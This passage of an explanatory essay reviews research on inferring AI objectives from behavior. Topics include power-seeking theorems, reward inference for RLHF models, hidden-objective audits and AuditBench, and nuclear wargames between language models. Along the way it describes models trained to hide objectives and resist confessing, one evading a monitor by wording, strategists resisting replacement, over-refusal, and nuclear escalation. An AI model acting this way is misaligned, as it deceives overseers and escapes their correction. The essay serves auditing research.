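Players in a game, like a single agent, reveal more when they choose noisily. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies zero-sum games in which both players choose like Cao and colleagues' noisy agent, so the log odds between two actions equal the difference in their expected payoffs divided by the noise level λ. The players are in a "quantal response equilibrium" when each responds this way to the frequencies with which the other actually chooses each action.

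In the war over the fort and the port, with λ = 1, the strategist attacks the fort 51 percent of the time and the enemy guards it 74 percent of the time. Suppose the observer knows that attacks on guarded targets are worth 0 but doesn't know the value F of an unguarded fort or the value P of an unguarded port. The two players' behavior gives two equations:

0.26 × F − 0.74 × P = λ × 0.04

0.51 × F − 0.49 × P = λ × 1.04

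With λ = 1 and unrounded percentages, the only solution is F = 3 and P = 1. To find it, the observer needed to see the enemy's responses as well as the strategist's behavior, because the strategist attacks the two targets almost equally often.

If one player has m actions and the other has n, their behavior gives m + n − 2 equations. With 20 actions each, that is 38 equations for 400 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, such as ground gained or troops lost. They prove that the observer can determine the weights if and only if d of the equations are independent. So this example allows at most 38 features, and the players' behavior must be varied enough to separate them. The observer must also know λ and have the right list of features. If the list includes only military features and omits keeping command, the observer can't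 learn from it that the strategist cares about keeping command.

### Low stakes or a careless player?

As with a single agent, the observer can't infer the scale of the payoffs without knowing λ. Doubling λ in the two equations above doubles both solutions, to F = 6 and P = 2. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the problem as telling a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational player in a high-stakes game. Both players choose the better option most of the time, and equally often, because the higher stakes offset the second player's carelessness.

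Virk and colleagues solve this by assuming the overall size of the payoff weights. They prove that an observer can then recover both the weights and λ if the equations are independent enough and the players don't choose purely at random. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimate of λ is wrong by the same factor. For instance, if the true size is 5 and λ is 2, an observer who assumes a size of 1 will estimate λ at 0.4. The relative weights are still correct, so the observer learns that the fort matters three times as much as the port, but not how much either matters.

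The difference matters to anyone who wants to influence the player. Take two strategists that both choose the hill road over the river road 73 percent of the time. The first has λ = 1 and values the hill road 1 unit more than the river road. The second has λ = 10 and values it 10 units more. A bonus worth 1 unit for taking the river road cancels the first strategist's preference, so it takes the hill road half the time. The second still takes it 71 percent of the time. The leaders could therefore learn how much more a strategist values the hill road by offering such a bonus, but only if they already knew how much the bonus was worth to the strategist.

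### Winning as a means to other ends

A win by itself is especially weak evidence of an agent's final aims, even compared with the choices the agent made during the contest. Winning brings resources, information and freedom of action, which are useful for most final aims. An agent that wants to win for its own sake and one that wants the spoils for something else therefore both have good reason to win.

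Turner, Smith and colleagues made part of this idea precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a situation s as an average over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward that an agent with reward function R could get from s onward. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front converts a total over time into an amount per step. A state has high power if an agent could do well from it under many different reward functions.

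A theorem by Turner and colleagues compares two actions. If the options that remain after the first action include a copy of every option that remains after the second, then the first is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. Options count as copies if they match once the situations are relabeled. Turner and colleagues count reward functions by taking any reward function, or any probability distribution over them, and considering every way of shuffling the rewards among the situations.

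Suppose a strategist can either hand back command, which always ends in retirement, or keep it and choose among four other final situations. If it is patient enough to care only about where it ends up, it should keep command unless retirement has the highest reward of the five. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five situations, and keeping command is optimal in 96 of them.

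The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can fully observe, rewards that depend on the situation, and an agent that plans perfectly. The version about final situations also needs a discount factor close to 1. The most demanding condition is the symmetry between the two sets of options. If we distinguish ten kinds of retirement, each with its own reward, handing back command is optimal for ten-fourteenths of the assignments. Like the counting argument, the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce any of these reward functions. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

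In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions how far the general idea extends by asking what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to choose. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and leave more options later. He doesn't find a general bias toward the other means Nick Bostrom listed, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

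Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), thinks the claim that power serves many aims has some truth, but doubts that it predicts much. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a general with a large army and no money has more power than one with a full treasury and no army if the aim is to hold a province, but less if the aim is to buy one. Tarsney expects the claim to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

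These objections count against using the theorem to predict what an agent with unknown aims will do. The leaders, however, know what their strategist did and want to infer its aims. Its wins don't help them do this if winning serves all the aims they are trying to tell apart, even if it doesn't serve most conceivable aims. Under this government, a strategist that wants to keep its command has to win, whether or not any general theorem about power is true.

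Even if Gallow's and Tarsney's doubts are right, the record can still rule out some aims. A competent strategist that wanted the enemy to prevail, or wanted peace at any price, would be very unlikely to have won thirty campaigns. The leaders can also learn from occasions when the strategist gave up an advantage that would be useful for most aims. Returning two columns of troops that it no longer needed for the war would be some evidence against a desire for command, unless it expected the government to replace it for refusing.

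## How well has the inference worked on real AI systems?

Researchers have tried to infer the objectives of real AI systems, mostly language models. In the most useful experiments, they train the system themselves so they can compare the inferred objective with the one they tried to give it. Their methods often reproduce a system's behavior closely even when the inferred objective is not close to the real one.

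### Inferring a reward from a model's answers

Three recent papers apply IRL to language models in much the same way. Each compares a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a separate program called a reward model scores the language model's answers, and training adjusts the language model to raise those scores. The observer sees both versions' answers to the same prompts and tries to infer which kinds of answers the reward model scores highly. The researchers chose the reward model, so they can check the inference against it.

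This is easier than inferring the strategist's objective. Each answer gets a single reward and has no later consequences, so the observer doesn't have to separate the reward for an action from the value of what comes later. The observer also has the model from before the training, as if the leaders could see how the strategist would have fought without a reason to win.

Some ambiguity remains even so. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, assume that RLHF changes the probability of each answer like this:

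probability after = probability before × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original version, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose training makes one answer to a prompt four times as likely and another half as likely. Then the first answer's reward must be higher than the second's by β × log 8, or about 2.08β. But adding 50 to the reward for every answer to that prompt would change only Z(x), so the observer can't compare the rewards of answers to different prompts. The behavior of Cao and colleagues' noisy agent likewise left one number undetermined in every situation.

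### How wide the set of fitting rewards stays

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to measure how much ambiguity was left. They used RLHF to make several small and mid-sized language models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They then collected pairs of short continuations of the same prompt, one from before training and one from after.

Their candidate rewards are weighted sums of the numbers in a model's internal representation of a text. They assume that the trained model's continuation usually has the higher reward, and that this becomes more certain as the gap in reward grows. They calculate how probable every possible set of weights is, given the pairs, rather than picking one set. For the version of Llama with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the average of these rewards was higher for the trained model's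 continuation 75 percent of the time. The figure was 77 percent for a version with eight billion parameters, and about 73 percent for both when Bou and colleagues repeated the test with a reward for helpfulness.

Bou and colleagues measure how wide the range of plausible rewards is by adding up the logarithms of the variances of all the weights. This sum was −196 when they ran the inference once, and −897 when they ran it in five rounds, each starting from the result of the last. They conclude that the five rounds greatly reduced the ambiguity, even though the reward's accuracy at picking out the trained model's continuations hardly changed, going from 76.0 to 75.2 percent.

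The reduction of 701 is smaller than it looks because it is spread across 2,048 reward weights, one for each number this version of Llama uses to represent a text. The typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16 percent. The cause of the reduction is also unclear. In an exact Bayesian calculation, five rounds on five parts of the evidence give the same result as one round on all of it, so any narrowing caused by the splitting itself comes from Bou and colleagues' approximation. The observer can learn more about the model only from additional pairs.

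The range also covers only the rewards Bou and colleagues considered, which are all weighted sums of those 2,048 numbers. If the true reward has another form, the observer can become very confident about a wrong answer. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may not suit complex behavior.

In their most practical test, the researchers trained the original model again, using the inferred reward in place of the toxicity classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce nontoxic but meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did. An inferred reward can therefore score existing answers passably and still be a bad training target, because maximizing it leads to answers that neither version of the model had given before.

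An observer can at least use the method to detect unfamiliar cases. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured how much the plausible rewards differed in scoring each continuation. The scores differed more for an altered case than for an ordinary one about 87 percent of the time, while the toxicity classifier's scores distinguished the two little better than chance. This result partly follows from the method, because plausible rewards that are weighted sums tend to differ more on any text with extreme features. A similar check could show the leaders that a peace offer is unlike anything in the record, but not how the strategist would respond to it.

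### Better predictions from a worse objective

The same five researchers tried a different approach in *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), giving extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, because they expected these to be the most informative. They tested it on models of 135 to 410 million parameters, using 20,000 pairs for each model and again using a toxicity classifier as the true reward.

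They measured two kinds of success. One is how well the inferred reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The other is its distance from the true reward. To calculate this, they shift each list of scores so that it averages zero, rescale it so that the absolute values add up to 1, and add up the differences between the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists match and 2 if they are exact opposites. These are the results for one model, where "margin" and "entropy" are two standard ways of fitting a reward:

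| Method | F1 score | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard, entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on errors, found with true labels, margin | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Extra weight on errors, found with true labels, entropy | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on close calls, found from behavior alone, margin | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Extra weight on close calls, found from behavior alone, entropy | 0.802 | 0.822 |

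The two versions that used behavior alone were the best at classifying text, but the rewards they inferred were the furthest from the true one. Patel and colleagues write that their behavior-only method came closest to the true reward, but their table contradicts this. The methods that came closest found errors using the true toxicity labels, which contain information about the objective that an observer of behavior wouldn't have.

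The two measures can diverge. Suppose the true scores of four texts are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the inferred scores are 1, 3, −3 and −1. Counting negative scores as toxic classifies all four texts correctly, but the inferred scores misidentify the most toxic text, and the distance between the lists is 1, half the maximum.

Patel and colleagues also prove that their stricter treatment of difficult pairs shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But in the margin version, shrinking the set may not rule out any objective. Suppose the preferred answer must beat the other by at least 1 in ordinary pairs and by at least 2 in difficult ones. A reward that favors every preferred answer by exactly 1 fails this test, but it passes if we double all its values. Doubling the values doesn't change what the reward favors, so the stricter test has excluded only one scaling of the same objective.

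The method did have practical benefits. When Patel and colleagues trained a model on the new kind of reward, about 6 percent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9 percent for a model trained on a standard inferred reward and 4 percent for one trained on the true reward.

### Matching behavior or recovering the objective?

Beigi and colleagues tested their method on five reward models. They used each one to train Llama-2-7B, then trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from among four answers by the original model. They used the network's scores as the inferred reward.

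The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives it as at least 0.89 in every case, but its table doesn't support this.) The two rewards ranked a pair of answers the same way 84 to 88 percent of the time. Beigi and colleagues then trained a new model on each inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the model they were trying to reproduce. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

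The new models behaved almost like the originals, although the inferred rewards ranked roughly one pair of answers in seven differently from the true ones. Beigi and colleagues say they want a reward that explains how training changed the model's behavior, and that they don't need to recover the exact one.

They also compared their method with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without building a separate reward. The model trained this way won 49.6 percent of comparisons, against 48.1 percent for the model trained on the inferred reward. An observer can copy a model's behavior almost perfectly without writing down any objective, so a good copy is weak evidence that the observer has found the right objective.

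An explicit reward can still help people find and correct bad behavior. Beigi and colleagues broke theirs into features and looked for those that were unusually active in known bad answers. For a model that padded its answers, they found 22 such features, covering habits like restating the question and adding needless caveats. In an overcautious model, penalizing the features they found reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23 to 8 percent, and the model still refused about 91 percent of harmful ones. But the method needs 100 to 500 examples of the bad behavior, so it works only for problems that people have already noticed.

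All three papers also define the "true" objective generously, as the reward that the researchers used in training, which may differ from what the model learned to pursue. Brown and Young's agents learned to find red crosses, but many of them put more weight on crosses than on red things. To detect that kind of difference in a language model, the researchers would need prompts for which the training reward and alternative rewards score different answers highest, but the papers mostly test their rewards on the same kind of text that they used for training.

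### Comparing behavior with internal representations

Arghal and colleagues knew the model's objective in their grid experiment because they had stated it in the instructions. The model picked a best move 97 percent of the time on 7 × 7 grids but only 79 percent of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Many of its wrong moves made sense given the inaccurate maps decoded from its activations, so the drop needn't mean that it pursued the goal less on large grids.

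These maps are more useful for explaining the model's mistakes than for predicting its moves in general. On grids of every size, its moves suited the real grid at least slightly more often than the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by considering up to ten likely positions for the model and the goal instead of one. But considering more positions gives each move more ways to count as sensible, so some improvement was likely whatever the model was doing.

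The maps' contents also depended on when the researchers looked. Before the model reasoned about its move, a classifier could label about 75 percent of the squares correctly, but afterward only 60 percent. The model's next move became easier to read, with accuracy rising from 42 percent to 66 percent. Someone who checked only after the reasoning might think the model had a much poorer picture of the grid than the one it had used.

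The behavioral tests showed that the model sometimes collected keys it did not need, which the internal analysis had missed. Arghal and colleagues placed a key on some grids that had no door to open. The model collected the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. Its instructions gave it no reason to do this. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

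The map classifiers couldn't have found this attraction, because they could label a square only as the model, the goal, a wall, open space or padding. Researchers who look inside an agent still have to guess what it might care about. Leaders who searched their AI strategist's activations for plans to defeat the enemy could easily overlook a representation of the strategist's own job security.

### Utility functions fitted to stated choices

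Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between many pairs of possible outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They found that larger models' choices were more consistent with a single utility function. Nobody planted these preferences, so there is no known answer to check the fitted functions against.

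A fitted utility is informative only if the choices don't depend on the wording of the question. Suppose a model prefers a quick peace to a longer war with better terms 80 percent of the time when the question mentions casualties, and 40 percent of the time when it mentions security. If the log odds of each choice equal the difference in utility, peace is 1.39 better under the first wording and 0.41 worse under the second. Someone who pooled the answers would conclude that peace is 0.41 better and predict that the model chooses it 60 percent of the time, which is wrong for both wordings.

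The order of the options can cause a similar problem. If a model always picks the first option and the researchers average over both orders, the model will seem exactly indifferent between every pair of outcomes.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found this kind of instability when they tested the cultural preferences of leading language models. The preferences often changed with the format of the question, and a model's answers on some cultural topics did little to predict its answers on others. A good fit to one set of questions is therefore not enough to show that a fitted utility reflects a model's real preferences. Some fitted utilities may still do so, since a model could be consistent about some things and not others.

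Even perfectly stable choices might not reveal what a model would do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that people can catch a liar by comparing words with actions, but a model that only converses has no clear distinction between the two. An AI strategist that wants to keep its command could say it prefers peace no matter how the leaders phrase the question.

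### Searching for a planted objective

The experiment closest to the leaders' problem comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to favor recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that training had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

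Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. The formal results would lead us to expect this, but only one team worked without that access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The successful teams also had more than one advantage, since anyone searching the training data could read about the planted flaws directly instead of inferring them from the model's behavior or activations.

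AI systems have since played the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator found the objective in 13 percent of runs. The investigator could converse with the model, analyze data and use tools for examining the model's internals, but it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

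One model with one objective can't show which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They trained models to show each behavior in two ways, with 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 documents that described it. They also used a milder and a stronger form of training to stop the models from confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

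The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. It did best on behaviors that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, which it could notice without knowing what to look for.

The most effective tool also relied on behavior. It had another model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The investigator succeeded in 58 percent of runs with this tool. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, so the variety of the openings seems to have mattered more than the format.

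Tools that examine or alter a model's activations did worse than the best behavioral tools, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22 percent. This complicates the lesson of Anthropic's audit, in which only the teams with access to more than the model's behavior succeeded. An observer who can put the model in many unusual situations may learn more than one with a poor view of its internals. The leaders can't do either by reading reports of past campaigns.

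Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator less accurate. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated tester that probes models for bad behavior. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, it then correctly identified models that defer too much to users. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Other tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into the right guess.

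The way the researchers planted a behavior also made a large difference. For models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the best tool raised the success rate to 87 percent. For models that learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training, the tool lost most of its advantage. An objective that a strategist picked up by accident might be easier or harder to find than either kind of planted behavior, and these experiments don't show which. The models might also behave differently if they notice a test, and *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that automated audits are usually easy to distinguish from real use.

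### Are the planted objectives real?

These tests assume researchers know what the model is trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they often don't, even when they designed the test and labeled the answers themselves.

One example comes from MASK, a benchmark for measuring whether models lie. The model's instructions describe it as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and knows about a security breach. When the president asks whether the documents are safe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro says they are. The benchmark counts this as dishonest. But Gemini also describes its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a scene in a novel. Its answer fits both an attempt to deceive the president and an attempt to give the user a good story.

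In another case, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It might have been planning to deceive the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of using harsher words for some applicants without representing the monitor. To find out which, someone would have to vary what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its summaries change.

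Planting an objective through training doesn't avoid the problem, because training shapes what a model does but may leave its beliefs and aims uncertain. Researchers still have to check what the model learned with the same methods they would use on any other model. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that each of their models showed its planted behavior more often than the original Llama did. But they had trained each one to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, so a model that seems secretly loyal to a country might only be playing a character with that loyalty.

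The tests are still useful, especially when an investigator fails. If it can't find a habit that researchers deliberately put in a model, nobody should rely on it to find an objective that arose by accident. Success is harder to interpret, because an investigator that reports "this model favors a certain country" has found a pattern in the model's behavior that several objectives could produce.

Outside the laboratory, there are no labels showing an agent's true objectives. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and concluded only that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how an evaluation was scored.

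## What can a record of victories tell leaders about an AI strategist?

Suppose the government's AI strategist won 380 of 400 wargames before it was given command of the army, and has since won all thirty of its real campaigns. The leaders can conclude that the army will probably win when the strategist plans this kind of war against this kind of enemy. If its true success rate were below 90 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of winning thirty campaigns in a row.

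That calculation assumes that the campaigns were alike and that the next one will resemble them. The wargames covered a wider range of conditions, but a wargame usually ends when one side wins, and nobody dies in it. How the strategist treated simulated soldiers may therefore reveal little about how it treats real ones.

### Four things the leaders would want to know

The leaders probably have the most evidence about how the strategist weighs casualties, because almost every campaign involves a choice between a plan with fewer deaths and one more likely to succeed. Suppose it can storm a town with a 95 percent chance of success and 5,000 deaths, or besiege it with a 90 percent chance and 2,000 deaths. Storming raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points but causes 3,000 more deaths. A strategist that storms must think the town is worth more than 3,000 ÷ 0.05 = 60,000 lives, and one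 that besieges must think it is worth less. A few dozen such choices could narrow this estimate considerably, if the staff recorded the plans that the strategist rejected and can estimate how many deaths each would have caused.

A strategist may spare soldiers because it will need them later, or because the government replaces commanders who waste them. To learn whether it also cares about the soldiers themselves, the leaders would have to watch it in the last week of the war, when no later campaign needs the troops, but the war is still going on.

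Leaders know less about the strategist's attitude to escalation. Suppose the enemy has a powerful ally that might join the war. A strategist that runs a 1 percent risk of drawing the ally in during each campaign has a 74 percent chance of keeping it out for thirty campaigns, while one that never runs the risk will always keep it out. Thirty campaigns without the ally therefore multiply the odds in favor of the cautious strategist by only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35. Leaders would learn the most from watching a strategist that is about to lose and can save itself only by a dangerous escalation, but one that always wins is seldom in that position.

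The campaigns give leaders almost no evidence about what postwar order the strategist wants. One strategist might want a defeated enemy that recovers and trades, while another might want one too weak to fight again. Both would bomb the enemy's power stations if that brought victory closer. A month before the surrender, with victory already certain, only the second would still want to bomb them. Such choices might come up near the end of a campaign, but to learn from them, leaders would have to know how much destruction victory required.

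Some decisions threaten the strategist's authority because they would make it easier to replace. For instance, the leaders might ask it to train human planners or to advise on whether ministers should have a veto over its orders. A strategist with objective C, which keeps command after winning, would have a reason to resist. But a government that is winning seldom makes such requests, so the record probably contains few of these decisions. The leaders can create them without faking anything. They could actually hand one front to human officers for a month, although a patient strategist might accept that to keep command of the others.

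### The observer's handicap

An observer can rule out an objective only by showing that a different order would have served it better. In the two-decision war, that took one line of arithmetic. In a real war, someone has to work out how the campaign would have gone under every serious alternative, and the leaders employ the strategist because it does this better than they can.

A strategist's staff can wrongly suspect it of a hidden aim or fail to notice one it has. Suppose it halts for three days at an undefended river. The staff see no military reason for the halt and conclude that it wants to prolong the war, but it may have foreseen a trap that they missed. Or suppose the staff assume that a strategist that wanted to keep its command would lose a battle now and then, and they trust this one because it never has. Their assumption only reflects what they would do in its place. A better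 planner with the same aim might win every battle and make itself indispensable.

More cases help if the staff's errors are independent. Suppose the best order for victory typically has a chance of winning 2 percentage points higher than the best order for keeping command, and the staff's estimates of such differences are typically off by 5 points. In a single decision, they will identify the better order for victory only about two-thirds of the time. Over 100 decisions, the typical error in their average estimate falls to half a point, which is small enough to detect the difference. But if the staff misunderstand something the strategist understands, such as how fast the enemy can repair its railways, the same mistake affects every estimate and doesn't average out.

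The handicap is only partial, because people can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have devised. The staff may see the point of the halt once the strategist explains it or the trap is sprung. A second AI system could also calculate the best order under each candidate objective, but it would need an accurate model of the war and the leaders' trust.

### How a deadline changed conduct in simulated nuclear crises

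In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such models already advise human strategists.

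On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models didn't see, where 175 is nuclear posturing, 450 is the start of tactical nuclear use, 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side on a given turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

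In nine games the scenario set no deadline, and in twelve it did. These are the results of the 18 games between different models:

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one.

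GPT-5.2's opponents could see its earlier moves and still misjudged it. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it had announced. As the deadline approached, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear one. In another game, Claude had almost won on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 hadn't carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

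Leaders who had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have concluded that it would avoid nuclear weapons in any war. They would have been wrong, but its aims need not have changed when it faced a deadline, because the same reward function can produce both restraint and nuclear use. Suppose a player values a win at 1 and a loss at 0, subtracts 0.5 for using nuclear weapons, and thinks a nuclear strike would give it a 90 percent chance of winning. Striking is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the player has plenty of time and sees a 60 percent chance of winning by other means, waiting is worth 0.6, so it waits. On the last turn of a losing game, waiting is worth 0, so it strikes.

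Payne, for example, suggests that RLHF (training on human feedback) made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Another explanation is that GPT-5.2 played badly when it had time, because it tended to expect more restraint from its opponents than they showed.

It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2 chose all-out nuclear war in the two games that ended that way. In his main text, Payne attributes both outcomes to a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one, but in some footnotes he describes all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice. Its opponent couldn't have told the difference, because the game showed each player what the other side did but not whether it was an accident.

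The games also contain an example of the observer's handicap. When the stakes were low, Claude nearly always did what it had announced. When they were moderate, its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", but Payne, who could read Claude's private reasoning, thinks it was a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2 seems not to have considered that the mismatch could be part of a plan, and it lost that game.

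No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when losing. This looks relevant to the peace offer, but a dislike of peace is only one possible explanation. Payne suggests that the models' training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The rule that gave territory to the more aggressive side may also have taught them that conceding leads to defeat.

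The games have serious limits as evidence of the models' objectives. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline against other models. The instructions also gave each leader a biography and a temperament, such as "cautious" or "unpredictable", so the models may have been playing a part. They had to explain every choice, but those explanations are also behavior that an observer has to interpret. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed, and developers have since released much stronger models.

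### An adviser who may be a friend or an enemy

GPT-5.2's earlier restraint made its sudden escalation more effective, whether or not it had planned this. An adviser can use honesty in the same way. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser who is either a friend, who wants what the leaders want, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The leaders don't know which, and only the adviser's conduct can show that it is reliable. A friend tells the truth, while an enemy can either lie at once or earn trust with good advice and use that trust to deceive the leaders later.

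A simplified example shows how much leaders can learn from a good record when an enemy would also build one. Suppose the leaders gain 1 in each campaign if they follow honest advice and lose 1 if they follow a lie. After the thirtieth campaign comes a peace settlement, where good advice will gain them 100 and bad advice will lose them 100. The enemy gains whatever they lose. The leaders think there is an 80 percent chance that the adviser is a friend, so they follow its advice, but they will ignore it once they catch it lying.

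An enemy that lies in the first campaign gains 1 and then nothing more. One that serves honestly for thirty campaigns loses 30, then gains 100 by lying about the settlement, and finishes 70 ahead. So every enemy serves honestly until the settlement. Friends and enemies therefore have identical records until then, so after thirty campaigns of excellent advice the leaders should still think there is an 80 percent chance that the adviser is a friend.

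Now suppose the settlement is worth only 20. An enemy adviser that served honestly for thirty campaigns would end up 10 behind, so it would lie at once. The same thirty campaigns of good advice would then prove that the adviser was a friend. An enemy would wait only if the settlement were worth more than 31. What leaders can learn from the record therefore depends on whether an enemy would have gained by betraying them sooner.

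Honest advice can also earn trust gradually if the leaders begin by doubting the adviser. Suppose only one adviser in three is a friend, and a bigger decision will follow the first one. If all enemies told the truth at first, the leaders would learn nothing and would still distrust the adviser when the bigger decision came. If all enemies lied at first, one honest answer would prove that an adviser was a friend, so an enemy would do better to tell the truth. In equilibrium, some enemies lie and others tell the truth. If half of them lie, the advisers who tell the truth are equally likely to be friends or enemies, so one honest answer raises the chance that an adviser is a friend from 33 to 50 percent.

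A strategist that wants to keep its command also benefits from victories, so it isn't an enemy in Sobel's sense. It loses nothing by serving honestly for thirty campaigns, so it has even less reason to reveal itself early than an enemy would. The leaders' trust also gives it more to exploit. In a model of wartime espionage by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy listening to a target always waits until the target speaks more openly before using what it hears.

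When leaders are unsure of both an adviser's skill and its integrity, honest advice may teach them only about its skill. Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, find that an expert who cares enough about seeming skilled and unbiased may report truthfully. The person taking the advice then learns about the expert's ability but not its bias, which they can learn about only when some experts misreport. Good advice now can therefore leave leaders less able to choose whom to trust later.

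A loyal adviser might also lie to protect its reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but doesn't want to look biased. If the adviser cares enough about this, its advice conveys no information. Suppose the enemy offers peace terms that contain a trap. A strategist that wants victory ought to advise against accepting them, but the leaders may then suspect that it wants to keep its command. It might recommend acceptance so that they will listen to it next time. Its answer would then be weaker evidence than the earlier calculation assumed, because both kinds of strategist might give it.

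### How governments judge each other's intentions

Governments have long tried to infer their rivals' aims from what the rivals do. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis, in a 1970 book, distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily whatever its intentions, from indices, which demand too much of an actor, or are too much a part of it, to be faked. The strategist's statement that it is loyal is a signal. Thirty victories are an index of skill, because an incompetent system couldn't fake them, but not of loyalty. An index of loyalty would be something that only a loyal strategist would find worth doing, such as helping the ministers build its replacement.

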